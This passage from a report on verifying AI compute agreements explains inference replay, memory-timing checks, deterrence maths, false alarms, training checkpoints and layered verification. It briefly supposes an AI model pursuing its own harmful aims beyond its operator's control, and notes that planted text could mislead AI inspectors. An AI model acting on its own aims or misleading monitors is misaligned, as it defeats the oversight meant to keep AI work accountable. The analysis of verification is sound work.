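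A verifier could also test whether a pod has room for an undeclared model by filling its memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces and timing the answers. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives, during which the pod could do little else. The verifier times the answers because a server might fetch the data from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably tell local reads from remote ones.

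### Why a small chance of detection can deter

None of these checks is complete, and the reference design relies on deterrence to make up the difference. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the covert adversary as a model in cryptography. Cheating doesn't pay such a party when

q · L > G

where q is the chance of detection, L is the loss if caught and G is the expected gain. An open attacker can keep trying until something works, but a covert one has to escape every check on every attempt. Suppose three independent checks each have a 50% chance of catching a violation. The prover escapes all of them once with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. If it repeats the violation five times, its chance of never being caught falls to about 1 in 33,000.

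The calculation depends on the checks being independent. If all three computers share a software flaw, one trick may defeat them all. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could also build a copy of the equipment, rehearse in secret and use only the methods that reliably worked. The penalty must also be credible. Baker and colleagues list responses ranging from sanctions and export controls to withdrawing security guarantees, many of which would also hurt the country imposing them.

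Deterrence also requires that the people running the servers control what the model does. A model pursuing its own harmful aims might not be deterred by penalties for its operator, and its outputs would still replay correctly.

### False alarms and real mismatches

Readers of Cankaya's draft objected that an alarm deters cheating only if it usually means someone cheated. If honest operators set off many alarms, the verifier will learn to dismiss them, and a prover can cheat without evading the sample at all. The size of the problem follows from three numbers. If a share p of the sampled records break the rules, the check catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

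pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 0.1% of records are dishonest and the check catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of honest records, only about 8% of its alarms are genuine. That share rises to 99.9% if it wrongly flags only one honest record in a million.

The objection applies mainly to the screening in the last step of the design. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is a simple comparison, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud or a covert influence campaign takes judgement. The system overview proposes giving this task to AI inspectors, language models that read the sampled records. They will make mistakes, and someone could plant text in a record to mislead them. As a precedent, the overview cites Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing how people use Claude, and notes that Anthropic deliberately did not connect its output to automatic enforcement.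 But the prover keeps old records, so better inspectors can screen them again later, and a prover would have to fool those inspectors as well as the current ones.

A replay mismatch is easier to investigate because people can repeat the computation. If the three computers get different results, at least one result is wrong. If they agree with each other but not with the record, investigators can try other batch sizes or software versions. A match would show how the record was wrong, but not whether the cause was a logging bug or a lie. If nothing matches, either the hardware malfunctioned or the prover ran something else. The two sides could measure the normal rate of hardware faults in advance and treat a higher rate as suspicious.

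This advantage disappears if honest runs often fail to repeat, as in Lim and Yong's tests, because the mismatches would cause far too many false alarms. The parties would have to find and replace the components responsible before the agreement took effect. Even then, a prover that cheated only once could blame a hardware fault.

No technical test can determine how much doubt a government should accept before it accuses a rival. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly disruptive steps. The verifier could ask for an explanation, then open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks on part of the system, require a temporary shutdown of some servers or impose a partial penalty. Cankaya also calls for an agreed procedure but leaves its details open.

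### Why training is harder to check

In inference, a verifier can replay one request without the others, apart from complications such as a shared prefix cache. In training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + u(g₁, …, gₜ)

Here gₜ is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change, and u is the rule that turns the gradients so far into an update. To replay step 50,000, the verifier needs the weights after step 49,999 and the running averages that most update rules keep.

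Baker and colleagues describe a way to sample such a run. The prover saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs the training between two neighbouring ones. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 1,000 checkpoints would take up at least 200 TB in a 16-bit format. The verifier also has to confirm that each stretch begins with exactly the weights that ended the one before. Otherwise a prover could join pieces of different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the joins. If the replay is exact, the verifier can check every boundary with little computation by comparing hashes.

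Sampling is still weaker for training than for inference, because a single false stretch of training can change the finished model. If one stretch in 1,000 is false, checking 30 stretches at random has a 3% chance of finding it.

Exactness is also harder in training, because the backward pass, which computes the gradients, often uses atomic additions. A difference in the last bit at one step affects every later step, so two honest runs soon have different weights. Cankaya notes that FlashAttention-3 has an option that makes the threads take turns, and that DeepSeek already prefers deterministic kernels for training. A verifier could instead accept an approximate match. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but a tolerance again leaves room for tampering.

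In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training data, so the verifier also has to check the inference that produced it. One common defence is to fix a random order for the training data in advance, but this doesn't work when the data don't exist yet.

Monitoring the cables is also harder for training, because the GPUs constantly exchange gradients, while an inference pod can be largely self-contained. The monitored perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps have to work on much faster links. At 100 GB per second, traffic from a single tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only a sample.

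### Replay among other layers of verification

Replay and network taps can't reveal a data centre that nobody has declared. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier report on verifying AI agreements lists both knowing where the chips are and knowing what they do. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If replay catches false records 96% of the time but the verifier has a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the overall chance of detection is close to 20%, and more replay won't raise it.

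They propose six layers, each of which would try to cover every part of the problem by itself:

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Hard to secure, and might require replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
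| Analog sensors and re-running | Power readings to compare with the declared work, and replays of a sample of that work | The accounting is imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff members' accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the prover's help | Other countries can't easily check it |

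Re-running belongs to the same layer as the analog sensors. It tests whether the declared work is genuine, while the sensors test whether that work accounts for all the computing. Cankaya pairs re-running with network taps instead of sensors, and the two arrangements could operate together. Baker and colleagues mostly envisage approximate replays. An expert they interviewed estimated the overhead of emulating an AI chip at around 10,000 times, far above the tenfold overhead Cankaya allows for. The expert may have meant simulating a whole chip rather than only its rounding, but the gap is another reason to treat the lower figure with caution.

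Harack and colleagues group the verification options into chip features, separate devices, methods that rely on personnel, and methods that a state can use without the other side's cooperation. They consider personnel too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. New chip features would take years to spread, but separate devices might be ready after several months of focused work. In 2025, they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

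To find hidden machines, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction. This is a large task because NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, and many existing chips have not been tracked this way. Inspectors could also use satellite images and purchases of specialised equipment to identify suspicious sites. Staff are another source of evidence because large AI projects need many people, though automation may reduce the number. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254.

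The agreement determines how small a site the verifier must be able to find. Baker and colleagues consider only violations that need thousands of advanced chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out but would leave a significant share of AI work outside it.
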